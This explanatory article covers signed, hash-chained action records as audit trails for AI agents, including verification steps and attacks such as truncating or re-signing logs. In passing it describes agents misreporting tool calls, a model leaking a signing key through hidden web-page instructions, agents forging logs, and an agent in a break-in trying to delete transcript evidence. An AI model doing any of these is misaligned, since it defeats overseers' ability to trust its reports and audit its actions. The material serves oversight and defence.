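# Signed records of AI agents' actions as audit trails, and what Part 11, HIPAA and Sarbanes-Oxley require

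## What is an audit trail, and what does signing each action add?

An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what, when, and what changed. Companies have kept audit trails of work by employees and ordinary software for decades. They now need them for AI agents too, because agents have begun to change manufacturing batch records, open patient charts and post accounting entries. Relevant U.S. rules include 21 CFR Part 11, the Food and Drug Administration's regulation on electronic records and signatures; HIPAA, the health privacy law; and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs financial reporting by public companies.

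Signed action records are one proposed way to keep an audit trail for an AI agent. Each is a small, structured record of one action, with a digital signature and a link to the previous record so that later edits can be detected. Many specifications and tools call these records receipts.

### A short run of an agent

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, sends the model its input, runs whatever the model requests, and usually writes the log. Each request is a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the arguments for an action such as sending an email or updating a database row.

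Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a lesson in a beginners' course on agents, uses the example of Contoso Travel, a fictional agency whose agent looks up flights and books seats. In one possible run, a customer asks for a seat from Sydney to Los Angeles. The harness passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to `lookup_flights`, with the airport codes SYD and LAX as arguments. The harness queries the flight database, gets back a nonstop flight, QF11, priced at 1,850, and adds that result to the text it sends the model next. The model then requests a second tool call to book the seat. The harness runs it, and the model writes the customer a confirmation. The harness performed both actions that took place outside the model, the search and the purchase.

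In Microsoft's scenario, the agent has handled 50,000 bookings in a quarter when an auditor asks to see what it did. The company hands over its log files. The auditor then asks, "How do I know these logs were not edited?"

### Logs, audit trails and evidence

An audit trail is a record for a reviewer who was not there and may be reading it years later, so it must contain what that reviewer needs to answer their questions. A debugging log is for the developers who maintain a program. It holds error messages, timings and other details that help them find faults, and losing old entries usually matters little. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post on incident response, lists three questions that ordinary logging leaves open even when it works as intended: what the model saw, why it picked a given tool, and whose authority it acted under. The post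 recommends capturing the answers in the harness, because every prompt and tool call passes through it. It also warns against relying on the model provider's copy, which lasts 30 days under OpenAI's published defaults.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) note in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that a traditional log typically records that a payment went through, with no clear link to the instruction or the approval behind it. A developer tracing a fault can work without that link, but an auditor needs it to decide whether anyone authorised the payment.

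The volume of actions is a further difficulty. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) quotes Brian Kuan, who wrote the open-source audit tool halo-record, as saying that Hugging Face itself described reconstructing the actions by hand as impractical. Zorz calculates that a responder reading one action a minute would need twelve days to read them all. This is a reason to keep records regular enough for software to sort and check.

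An audit trail becomes evidence when someone with reason to doubt its producer relies on it. Ordinary logs fall short here because the company that runs the agent writes them, stores them and can change them, and disputes are often about that company's conduct. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, makes the same criticism of application logs, traces and vendors' audit consoles. Sending the logs to a central logging service doesn't solve the problem, since whoever operates the service can also alter or drop entries, as Farley (2026) observes in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*.

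Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a dispute of this kind. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents went wrong, but each company holds only its own log, which it could have altered before handing it over. Many agents never cause such a dispute, and Microsoft concedes that trusting whoever keeps the log is often acceptable for internal use.

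### Hashes, signatures and chains

Signed action records rest on two standard cryptographic tools and a way of combining them.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of some bytes. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any input, whether one word or a year of logs, into 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing any character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input that matches a given hash. Someone who recorded a file's hash last year can therefore check whether the file has changed since, even without a copy of the original. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, and anyone who edits the file can compute a new one.

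A digital signature ties a record's exact bytes to a key. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives out. Signing software uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the record. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the matching private key signed exactly those bytes, without a network connection or the signer's help. In Microsoft's example, the key belongs to the gateway through which the agent's calls pass. A valid signature therefore shows that the gateway's key signed the record, but not that a person approved the action.

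If records are only signed separately, someone can delete an awkward one and all the others will still verify. In a hash chain, each record also contains the hash of the one before it, so removing, inserting or reordering records leaves a mismatch where the change was made.

Sahu gives an example with two records. The first logs a decision on a coding agent's request to publish a software package on behalf of a user named alice. The second, twelve seconds later, logs alice's approval and contains the hash of the first. If someone changes "alice" to "mallory" in the first record, that record's signature no longer verifies and its hash no longer matches the one stored in the second, so a checking program reports a failure at both.

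This protection depends on who holds the private key. Someone who has only the records cannot alter them undetected, but someone who also has the key can rewrite a record and re-sign everything after it, and the result will verify. In most deployments, the company that runs the agent holds the key. Microsoft's lesson tells that company that an auditor "does not need to trust you", which is too strong for a chain that has never left the company's own systems. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper on anchoring agent records to a blockchain, more carefully argues that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may give tamper evidence but does not by itself free a reviewer from having to trust the operator. The usual remedy is to lodge a hash of the log, called an anchor, with an outside party.

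Even without an anchor, signing commits the company to the records it has already handed over. If a customer holds a signed record of a booking and the company later produces a different version signed with the same key, the company will have to explain why the two conflict.

### What a record per action adds

Many teams that run agents already keep a session log, which is one file with all the messages and tool calls of a run, or watch a trace, which is a timeline of the run on a vendor's dashboard. A company could just sign the whole session file when the run ends, but signing each action separately has several advantages.

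Each signed record can be shared on its own. The booking agency in the refund dispute could hand over the record of one purchase without disclosing the rest of the conversation or any other customer's. The record can also hold hashes of the arguments and the result instead of the data itself, and a reviewer who later receives the data can check it against the hashes. Reviewing a dashboard trace usually requires an account with the vendor and trust in what the vendor chooses to display.

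A harness that signs each record as the action happens fixes that record's contents before anyone knows there will be a dispute. A session file signed only at the end of the run can be edited until then, which could be weeks for a long-running agent. A chain of small records also shows where a check failed, while a failed signature over a whole file shows only that something in it changed.

Per-action records can also include blocked actions. One sample record in Farley's draft logs an agent's attempt to call a tool named `delete_database`, which the access policy refused because the agent's trust level was too low. A reviewer may care a good deal about that attempt, which the database's own log would probably not show.

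However, Sahu advises companies to leave prompts, message bodies and file contents out of these records, because records designed for long storage and outside inspection spread sensitive data further than ordinary logs do. A signed action record will therefore rarely show what input the model received or why it picked a tool. The company still needs the session log for that, and can at most put a hash of the log in the signed record.

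### Altered, complete, true

Discussions of signed records often run together questions that need separate answers. Was the record altered? Is it complete? Is it true?

Integrity means that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it. Signatures and hash chains help detect changes, but how reliably they do so depends on who holds the signing key.

A log is complete if every relevant action has a record. Suppose the travel agent booked a second seat by mistake and a fault kept the harness from recording it. The remaining records would still form a valid chain. Sahu states that the format supports the claim that nobody has altered the log, but not the claim that "this log shows everything the agent did".

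A record is true if it matches what happened. In Sahu's format, the signer supplies both the time of the action, taken from its own clock, and the entry for success or failure. If a harness logs a booking as successful when the airline rejected it, the record is false but its signature is still valid. A true record can also describe a mistake, such as booking business class for a customer who wanted the cheapest seat.

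*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain over the log a harness kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain missed them because software hashes a false entry the same way as a true one and cannot hash an entry that nobody wrote.

### The field in late 2026

The cryptography behind these records is much older than AI agents. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a scheme for keeping logs on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot forge entries from before the break-in. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach treated the keeper of the log as the untrusted party. They arranged the hashes in a tree so that auditors can confirm, without reading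 the whole log, that an entry is present and that today's log extends yesterday's.

People now disagree about the format of the record for agents, and there are many proposals. Sahu, in a document from August 2026, lists seven others that specify chained or otherwise verifiable records of agent actions, and says that the chaining, the signature scheme and offline checking are not new. All eight are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page states that drafts "have no formal status". A draft gains standing only through a further step, such as adoption by a working group or approval as an RFC, one of the IETF's series of finished documents. It lapses after six months at most unless its author posts a new version.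 Microsoft's lesson teaches the Farley format and describes it as "currently in the standards process", but the IETF's database lists the June version of that draft as an individual submission. A company that names one of these drafts in its compliance documents is citing the proposal of one person or a few.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session towards forming a working group on agent auditing, arguing in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) that existing logs and traces do not connect an action with the person who started it and the authority behind it. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that a session did take place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, but the IETF's posted agenda described it as "not a working group meeting" and ruled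 out presentations of draft solutions. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, in its final draft in 2026, sets out what information such logs should contain but, according to Sahu, prescribes no common record format with integrity properties.

Developers are already releasing software, although no standard has been settled. Besides halo-record, *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for having the receiving service sign the record, names Signet, Agent Receipts, AgentROA and other projects with overlapping aims in its acknowledgments and references. Commercial products have followed. Gillin (2026) reports in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* that the startup launched its tools in October. Some draft authors also have their own software. Sahu reports that a commercial macOS product already uses the format, and Farley lists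 packages published under the name of ScopeBlind, the affiliation Farley gives. It is hard to tell how many companies rely on any of this in production. Kuan told Zorz in August that the people trying halo-record were mostly engineers and security researchers "kicking the tires".

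## How is a signed action record made and checked?

Sahu specifies a complete record format in a short document and supplies test vectors, which are sample records made with a published key. Programmers use them to confirm that their own software produces the same bytes. The two records described earlier, a coding agent's request to publish a package and alice's approval twelve seconds later, come from this set.

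### The fields

A log in this format is a text file with one record on each line. Each record is a JSON object, a list of named values between braces, such as `{"success":true}`. The table shows both records, with the long values cut to their first eight characters.

| Field | What it holds | Line 1: request | Line 2: approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| `step_id` | A label for this action, unique in the log | `01J8Z7QX9K` | `01J8Z7QXB2` |
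| `action_id` | The kind of action | `kriya.gate.decision` | `kriya.gate.approval` |
| `params` | Details of the action | class `publish`, rule `npm-publish`, tier `approve` | rule `npm-publish`, approver `alice`, decision `approved` |
| `success` | Whether the action succeeded | `true` | `true` |
| `ts_ms` | Milliseconds since the start of 1970 | `1755300000000` | `1755300012000` |
| `actor` (optional) | The agent and the user | `claude-code`, `alice` | `claude-code`, `alice` |
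| `prev_hash` | Hash of the previous line | absent | `18a2a79a` |
| `public_key` | The signer's public key | `8a88e3dd` | `8a88e3dd` |
| `signature` | The signature | `ab6afa75` | `891dc88a` |

Neither line records the publication. The `success` value in line 1 applies to the decision about the request, so a reviewer needs another record to tell whether the package was published. The signer filled in the names in `actor` and `params`, and alice signed neither record.

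### From fields to signature

A signature covers an exact string of bytes, so the signer first has to write the record out in one agreed way. In Sahu's format, that string contains the first seven fields of the table, in order and with no spaces between them, but not `public_key` or `signature`. Inside `params`, the signer sorts names by character code at every level of nesting but keeps list items in their original order. If an optional field is absent, the signer omits it entirely instead of writing an empty value.

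In line 1 of the log file, the details stand in the order rule, tier, class:

`{"rule_id":"npm-publish","tier":"approve","class":"publish"}`

In the string that the signer signs, they stand in alphabetical order:

`{"class":"publish","rule_id":"npm-publish","tier":"approve"}`

The file therefore does not contain the signed string. The signer builds the string, signs it and discards it, so anyone who checks the record later has to rebuild it.

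The signer then applies Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. Ed25519 is deterministic, so any correct program produces the same signature from the same key and bytes. A programmer can test a program by signing the first record with the published test key. The signature should start with `ab6afa75`. If it doesn't, the program built a different string.

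### The link to the previous line

To write line 2, the signer hashes line 1 with SHA-256, exactly as it appears in the file, including its signature but not the line break after it. The signer puts the result in `prev_hash` and then signs line 2. Because `prev_hash` is one of the signed fields, the signature on line 2 also commits the signer to every byte of line 1. A signature on line 3 would commit the signer to both earlier lines.

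This arrangement allows only one writer per log. Suppose an agent makes two tool calls at once, and two processes each write a record linked to line 5. Both records carry valid signatures, but the second one in the file doesn't link to the line above it, so the check fails. Sahu advises giving each signer its own log and having readers merge the logs.

### Six checks

A verifier is a program that checks the log. It needs two inputs, the log and the signer's public key, and the auditor must get the key by some route other than the log. For each line, the verifier does the following:

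1. Parse the line as JSON.
2. Check that the required fields are there and hold the right types of value.
3. Rebuild the signed string from the fields.
4. Check the signature against that string, using the public key in the record.
5. On the first line, confirm that there is no `prev_hash`. On later lines, hash the line above and compare the result with `prev_hash`.
6. Compare the public key in the record with the key the auditor obtained separately.

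The sixth step is easy to leave out because a log can pass the other five without it. A forger can generate a new key pair, invent an entire log, sign every line and put the matching public key in each record. The log is consistent, and only the comparison in step 6 shows that it is forged. Farley has the same rule and calls a signature checked against a key from inside the record "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. Farley added the rule after a public test of an earlier draft revealed the gap.

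Sahu also requires the verifier to report where each failure occurred and forbids it to skip a line it cannot read. A program that skipped such lines would hide the events an auditor is looking for, such as someone inserting an unsigned line into the file.

### From alice to mallory

The third test vector is the edit from the earlier example, which replaces "alice" with "mallory" in the `actor` field of line 1. The edited line is still valid JSON with all its fields, so it passes steps 1 and 2. In step 3 the verifier rebuilds the string with "mallory", and in step 4 the old signature doesn't match, so the verifier reports a signature failure at line 1.

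The signature on line 2 is still valid, but step 5 fails there, and the verifier reports a chain break at line 2.

A forger can try to repair this. Putting the new hash into line 2 restores the link but invalidates the signature on line 2, which covers `prev_hash`. Deleting line 1 leaves a log whose first line has a `prev_hash`, which step 5 forbids. Without the private key, every repair makes another check fail, except deletion from the end. If line 2 is deleted, the unedited line 1 is a valid log of one record, and only information kept outside the log can show that line 2 existed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, reports the same pattern from a short test of its own log. The check caught changes to the tool, the timestamp and other fields at the altered entry, but missed deletions from the end.

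### Why the exact bytes matter

Steps 3 and 4 work only if the verifier rebuilds exactly the bytes that the signer signed. This is difficult because JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. One program may write a quantity as `1` and another as `1.0` or `1e0`. Programs also differ in the order of names, in spacing, and in whether they write a letter directly or as a numeric code. Each version has a different hash, even though the data is the same. The remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each value. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents over a network, has shared signing rules for programs in Rust and TypeScript. These rules had to fix the text encoding, the order of names, the format of numbers and the treatment of empty fields, because a difference in any of them makes verification fail.

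Fractions cause the most trouble. Most software stores them as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which can only approximate most decimal fractions, and programs differ in how many digits they print. Sahu therefore advises companies to keep fractions out of signed fields. A company can record a payment of 26,000.33 dollars as 2600033 cents, or as text in quotation marks.

The best-known canonical form, *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (RFC 8785), uses JavaScript's number format. `4.50` becomes `4.5`, `1E30` becomes `1e+30`, and `333333333.33333329` becomes `333333333.3333333`. Sahu's rules forbid exponents, so `1E30` would instead be written as a 1 followed by thirty zeros. JCS also sorts all fields alphabetically, which Sahu doesn't, and that difference alone will make valid Sahu records fail when a developer checks them with a standard JCS library.

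The third conversion above also dropped a digit, and that can hide a real change. Floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,992. Suppose a record contains an account number ending in 993 instead of 992, written as a plain number. A program that reads it as floating point and then applies JCS will write 992, so the same signature is valid for both account numbers. Rundgren and colleagues require such numbers to be written as text, which prevents the problem only if every developer follows the rule.

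*Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) divides these failures into two types. In the first, one object has several valid encodings, like the quantity written as `1` or `1.0`. In the second, several objects share one encoding, like the two account numbers. For an auditor, the first type mostly produces false alarms and the second produces missed changes, which are worse.

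False alarms can still keep an agent from using good data. In *Same Data, Different Bytes*, Gao and Clark (2026) asked six language models to check a forwarded dataset against its owner's published checksum before answering a question about it. In some trials the copy was equivalent to the original but written differently, for example with `34.0` in place of `34`. The models accepted the copy and answered correctly in 28.5% of these trials with an ordinary checksum tool, and in 98.8% with a tool that first converted numbers and text to a common form. The experiment shows that a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering, but not how often such differences arise in practice, because Gao and Clark chose the rewritings themselves. To guard against lost digits, their tool also reads every number back after writing the common form and stops if any value has changed.

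Even people who write these specifications make mistakes about which bytes to sign. In one early version of Farley's draft, one section had the signer sign the canonical record, while another had it sign a hash of that record. Michael Msebenzi later built a verifier from the text of the next version and found another contradiction about what the signature covers. The current draft still allows both an older and a newer layout, with different rules for building the signed string, and a verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject a valid record. Before relying on any format, an auditor should want at least the testing done in Sahu's case, where one program produced the test vectors and a second program verified them.

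### Hashing the line or hashing the data

Canonical form also matters for the chain, but the formats differ in what they hash. Sahu hashes the previous line as it appears in the file. Farley converts the previous record to JCS form and hashes the result. Sharif (2026) does the same in *Agent Audit Trail*, a broader logging format for agents.

Hashing the line lets the verifier check the chain without a canonical form, so two programs that handle floating-point numbers differently will still compute the same hash for a line. A chain of JCS hashes could miss the altered account number, but a chain of line hashes would catch it, as long as another record followed it, because the bytes in the file changed.

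The disadvantage is that the company must preserve every line byte for byte. Many databases and log tools parse JSON on import and rewrite it on export. If one of them sorted the details of line 1 alphabetically, the signature on line 1 would still verify, but the verifier would report a chain break at line 2 although no data had changed. A chain of JCS hashes would not break in this case. If a company already uses such tools for its logs, the safest approach under Sahu's format is to store the original file separately and use the database copy only for searching.

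The choice also affects fields that a signature doesn't cover. Sahu lets companies add fields, such as a number that ties the record to another system, and verifiers ignore them when rebuilding the signed string. Anyone can therefore change an added field without invalidating the record's signature. The next line in the log will reveal the change because it contains a hash of the record's whole line, but this check isn't available for the last record in a log or for a record that the company hands over on its own. A field that needs protection has to become part of the signed string, which requires a formal extension of the format. Sahu presents the hash's coverage of added fields as an advantage over re-canonicalised hashes, but the current drafts by Farley and Sharif also hash the entire record.

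Farley's format has less of this problem, since the signature covers everything in the main part of the record. Only the name of the signature algorithm and the label of the key are unsigned, and changing either makes the check fail. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme for catching false claims that agents make about their tools. Its sample record says that a search returned 3 results, but the software signs only the record's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Someone could change the 3 to a 4 and the signature would still verify. To catch the change, a reviewer would have to obtain the original output and count the results.

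### How other formats differ

Farley's format records access decisions. When an agent requests a tool, software between the two checks a policy and records the result: allow, deny, limit the rate, or wait for a person's approval. An "allow" record shows what Farley calls "permission, not performance", because the tool may have crashed or never run. The company needs a second record, made afterwards, to show what happened, but the absence of that record doesn't prove that anyone blocked the action.

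Sharif's format has seven kinds of record, including tool calls, responses, delegation to other agents and errors. The software marks each record as written before, during or after the action. It must log a refusal beforehand, because an entry written later cannot show that the policy stopped anything. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif asks for two records of every action that changes outside data, one of the authorisation and one of the outcome.

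Sharif's format requires the hash chain but makes signatures optional. Anyone who can write to an unsigned log can change an old record and recompute every later hash, and the chain will still verify. Without signatures or an anchor, the chain can detect accidents and careless edits but not deliberate forgery.

The optional signatures use ECDSA, an older scheme than Ed25519. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, (r, s). As Brömme describes, if (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a public constant, and anyone can swap one for the other without the private key. The swap leaves the record's content unchanged, but Sharif's chain hash includes the signature, so the next link breaks and the verifier must report tampering. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm this way but can't forge a record. The usual fix is to accept only the smaller of the two values of s, but Sharif's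 signing procedure lacks this rule.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, takes a different approach in which every record has the same length. For an event E, the software prepares k pieces of data φ₁(E), …, φₖ(E), covering such things as the inputs, the outputs and the model version. It hashes each piece with a function H and signs the list of hashes:

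ev = (H(φ₁(E)), …, H(φₖ(E))), σ = Sign(ev)

A separate step links the records. Starting from a string of zeros, the software computes ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ evⱼ), where ‖ joins two strings, so the last value depends on every record before it. Kao reports that 8 to 12 fields suffice for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. With 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature, each record takes 320 to 448 bytes, whether the event involved a single number or a large scan. By contrast, a long entry in an ordinary log can reveal that a patient had imaging done.

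Kao proves that one record cannot pass for two different events unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash. If both events passed, all k hashes would match. But the events differ in at least one piece of data, so two different inputs would have the same hash. The proof holds only if the designer has chosen the pieces so that different events always differ in at least one of them, which is again the problem of canonical form. A practical drawback is that the record contains only hashes, so a reviewer can read nothing in it and needs the original data from another system to check it.

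| Format | What a record covers | Chain | Who signs | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu | Any action the company chooses to log, with its outcome | Required; hashes the exact previous line | The enforcement point beside the agent (Ed25519) | None published |
| Farley | Chiefly a policy's decision on a tool call | Optional; hashes the previous record in JCS form | The issuer of the decision, typically a proxy in front of the tools (Ed25519 as the baseline) | None published |
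| Sharif | Seven kinds of event, before or after the action | Required; hashes the previous record in JCS form | Optional; the agent or, preferably, a separate component (ECDSA) | About 2 milliseconds per signed record |
| Kao | Any workflow event, as a fixed number of hashes | A separate step; a chain or a tree of hashes | Whoever produces the evidence (an Edwards-curve scheme, the family that includes Ed25519) | 28.4 microseconds per event |

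*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), a version for regulated companies, makes Farley's chain compulsory, according to Sahu's survey of the drafts.

The measurements in the table come from different machines and cover different work, so they can't be used to rank the formats. Kao used synthetic events, and Kao's employer, Codebat Technologies, has applied for patents on parts of the implementation. Sharif attributes nearly all of the 2 milliseconds to the ECDSA signature, yet *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds to make the same type of signature. *Notarized Agents*, which also encrypts the record, reports a median of 0.45 milliseconds of processor time per call.

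All of these times are small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports that all its checks on a request with one tool call take about 174 microseconds, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. That figure comes from a single benchmark on one laptop, with no test under heavy load, but for most agents speed is still a poor reason to go without signatures.

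### Why the model should not hold the key

Sahu has the enforcement point sign the record. This component allows or blocks each tool call, and may be part of the harness or a gateway between the harness and the tools.

The model is a poor choice to sign the records because it can write that it sent an email when no email went out, and the false statement would then carry a valid signature. It also doesn't observe its own actions and has only the harness's account of them. If the signing key were in the model's input, the model might repeat it, for instance after reading a web page with hidden instructions to do so. The enforcement point, by contrast, handles the actual requests and can record the ones it refuses.

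*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses this separation to test whether the model reports its tool calls honestly. The harness runs the tool, signs and stores a record, and gives the model the output with the record's identifier. If the model later cites a record that doesn't exist, the harness immediately detects that the model made up the call. The paper signs records with HMAC, a keyed hash for which the same secret creates and checks a signature. This works inside one company's software, but an outside auditor would need the secret to check anything and could then forge records too. Neither the company nor the auditor could then prove to a third party who wrote them.

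Sharif's draft is less clear on this point. It lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, and recommends a separate component with its own key for other agents. But its signing instructions specify "the agent's private key", so a developer who follows them literally could give the agent the key that the recommendation is meant to keep from it.

An agent that can run commands on the signer's computer may be able to forge records even if the key is kept out of the model's input. Sahu warns that anyone who can execute code with the signer's privileges can produce a valid log of events that never happened. A coding agent that runs under the same user account as the signer may be able to read the key file or request a signature from the signing program. The signer therefore needs an account, or preferably a machine, that the agent's commands cannot reach.

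Even then, the signer usually belongs to the company whose agent the auditor is examining, so some proposals add a second key. In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the caller can add its own signature to the same record. In *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives the call signs the record. If an airline signed the record of a booking, the travel agency could not replace that record with a different one without the airline's cooperation.

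## Who can detect a log that was shortened or rewritten?

None of the six checks can detect that someone deleted the newest records, or changed the history and re-signed it with the real key. To detect either, a reviewer needs information stored outside the log before the tampering.

Others besides a dishonest company might tamper with a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, into the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

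### A five-record example

Suppose the travel agency's agent leaves these five signed records:

1. Search for flights.
2. Book a business-class seat.
3. Charge the customer's card.
4. Book a second seat by mistake.
5. Charge the card again.

Someone deletes records 4 and 5 to hide the duplicate booking. Records 1 to 3 still have valid signatures and links, so the shorter log passes every check. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic because an intruder would want to remove the entries from just before the break-in.

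Rewriting the log without breaking its signatures requires the signing key, which the company holds. Suppose the customer had asked for economy and the company wants to hide the error in record 2. It changes "business" to "economy" and signs the record again. This changes the record's hash, so the company puts the new hash in record 3 and signs that record again, then does the same for records 4 and 5. The log is now consistent, and the four new signatures verify with the public key the auditor obtained separately, because the company signed with its real key.

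### A signed head held by someone else

The smallest remedy Sahu describes is a signed statement of the log's identity, the number of records and the hash of the latest one. Suppose the agency sends this statement, called a signed head, to its audit firm after record 5. If the agency later produces only three records, or five rewritten ones, the count or the hash of line 5 won't match the signed head. If the log has grown since then, the firm can still hash line 5 and compare the result with the signed head.

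A signed head protects the log only if the recipient keeps it and won't help the company replace it. A copy on another of the company's servers may stop an intruder, but not the company, which can sign a new head and overwrite the old one. Sahu's format leaves the definition of a signed head to a future revision, partly because some of the systems it is meant for can't reach an outside party. A company that adopts the format has to add this protection itself.

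Two companies can also hold hashes for each other. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998), the conference version of their 1999 paper, describes two machines that exchange their latest hashes, each recording the other's in its own log. If the travel agency and the airline did this, neither could rewrite records made before the exchange without contradicting the other's log.

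### Timestamp tokens

A company can also pay a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, defines the procedure. The company sends the hash of record 5, but not the record itself. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.

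The token proves that record 5 existed by the stated time, but not when the action happened. If the company invents a record today for a booking in March, it can get a valid token with today's date. The March date comes only from the company's clock, and the long gap between the two dates should make a reviewer suspicious. EU law presumes that the time in certain qualified tokens is accurate, but that is the time of the token, not of the action. The company can also copy the token into record 6 to prove that it wrote that record after the authority issued the token.

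Tokens give less protection against truncation, because the company usually stores them itself and can delete the last ones along with the last records. A fixed schedule helps, because a company that promised a token every hour can't obtain backdated tokens to fill the gap in a shortened log. But a company that planned ahead could keep two versions of the log, have both stamped every hour and later present the one it prefers. The other version could go undetected, because the tokens don't name the customer and the standard doesn't require the authority to publish a list of them.

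If someone steals the authority's key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including tokens from before the theft, unless other evidence separates the real ones from the forgeries. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as one safeguard. Because every key has a limited life, they also advise stamping old tokens again from time to time, which matters for records that a company must keep for many years.

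### Keys that change after every record

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, in which the logging machine replaces its key after every record and erases the old one, limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The machine starts with a secret key A₁ and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. It protects record j with a tag, Zⱼ, which it computes from the key Aⱼ and the current hash of the chain, Yⱼ:

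Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), then Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

MAC is a keyed hash, like the HMAC described earlier. An intruder who arrives after record 5 finds only A₆ and cannot work backwards to A₂, so any change to record 2 will leave it with a wrong tag. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₁ and check every tag. Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this kind of protection, in a similar scheme that numbers the entries.

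The intruder can still delete records 4 and 5. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice this at its next contact, but Ma and Tsudik object that it can't unless it knows how many records to expect. They are right about a log that is still open, because three valid records look the same whether the agent took three actions or five. The deletion becomes detectable when the log has to continue or close, because the intruder doesn't have A₄ and can't write a valid fourth record. An agent that runs continuously may keep its log open for a long time.

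Ma and Tsudik also found that checking only the latest tag can miss a change, although Schneier and Kelsey had treated that tag as covering everything before it. The intruder can change record 2, recompute the hashes, leave the old tags in place and write a record 6 with a valid tag. A verifier finds the change only by checking every tag.

Their own remedy is to fold each new signature into a single running signature and erase the earlier versions. To shorten the log to three records, an intruder would need the running signature as it stood after record 3, which no longer exists. However, a reviewer who wants to check one record has to verify the whole log.

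None of these schemes stops a company that controls its own logging machine from rewriting or shortening the log at any time. The company can do this by keeping a copy of A₁ or by saving the running signature after every record.

### Merkle trees and transparency services

With a simple chain, a reviewer checking one record against an outside hash has to process every later record up to that hash. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that record 8 is in a log of eight, the company supplies three hashes: one for record 7, one for records 5 and 6 together, and one for records 1 to 4. The reviewer combines them with the hash of record 8 and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so a log of one million records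 needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree begins with all the records of an older one, unchanged. If a reviewer holds the root computed after record 5, a company that has deleted or rewritten any of the first five records cannot produce this proof. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured more than 8,000 audits per second on their tree-based log. The proofs take little computation, but an auditor has to request them for tampering to be detected.

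A company could still show one root to its auditor and another to a customer. A transparency service makes this harder by keeping a single log outside the company that all reviewers can compare. Web browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this service. Unlike the drafts for agent records, it is an approved standards-track document, which the IETF published in June as RFC 9943.

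The company signs a statement, such as the head of its agent's log, and submits it to the service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to its log and returns a signed inclusion proof. The standard calls this proof a receipt, which is different from the action records that are also called receipts. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (2026) specifies how to encode these proofs.

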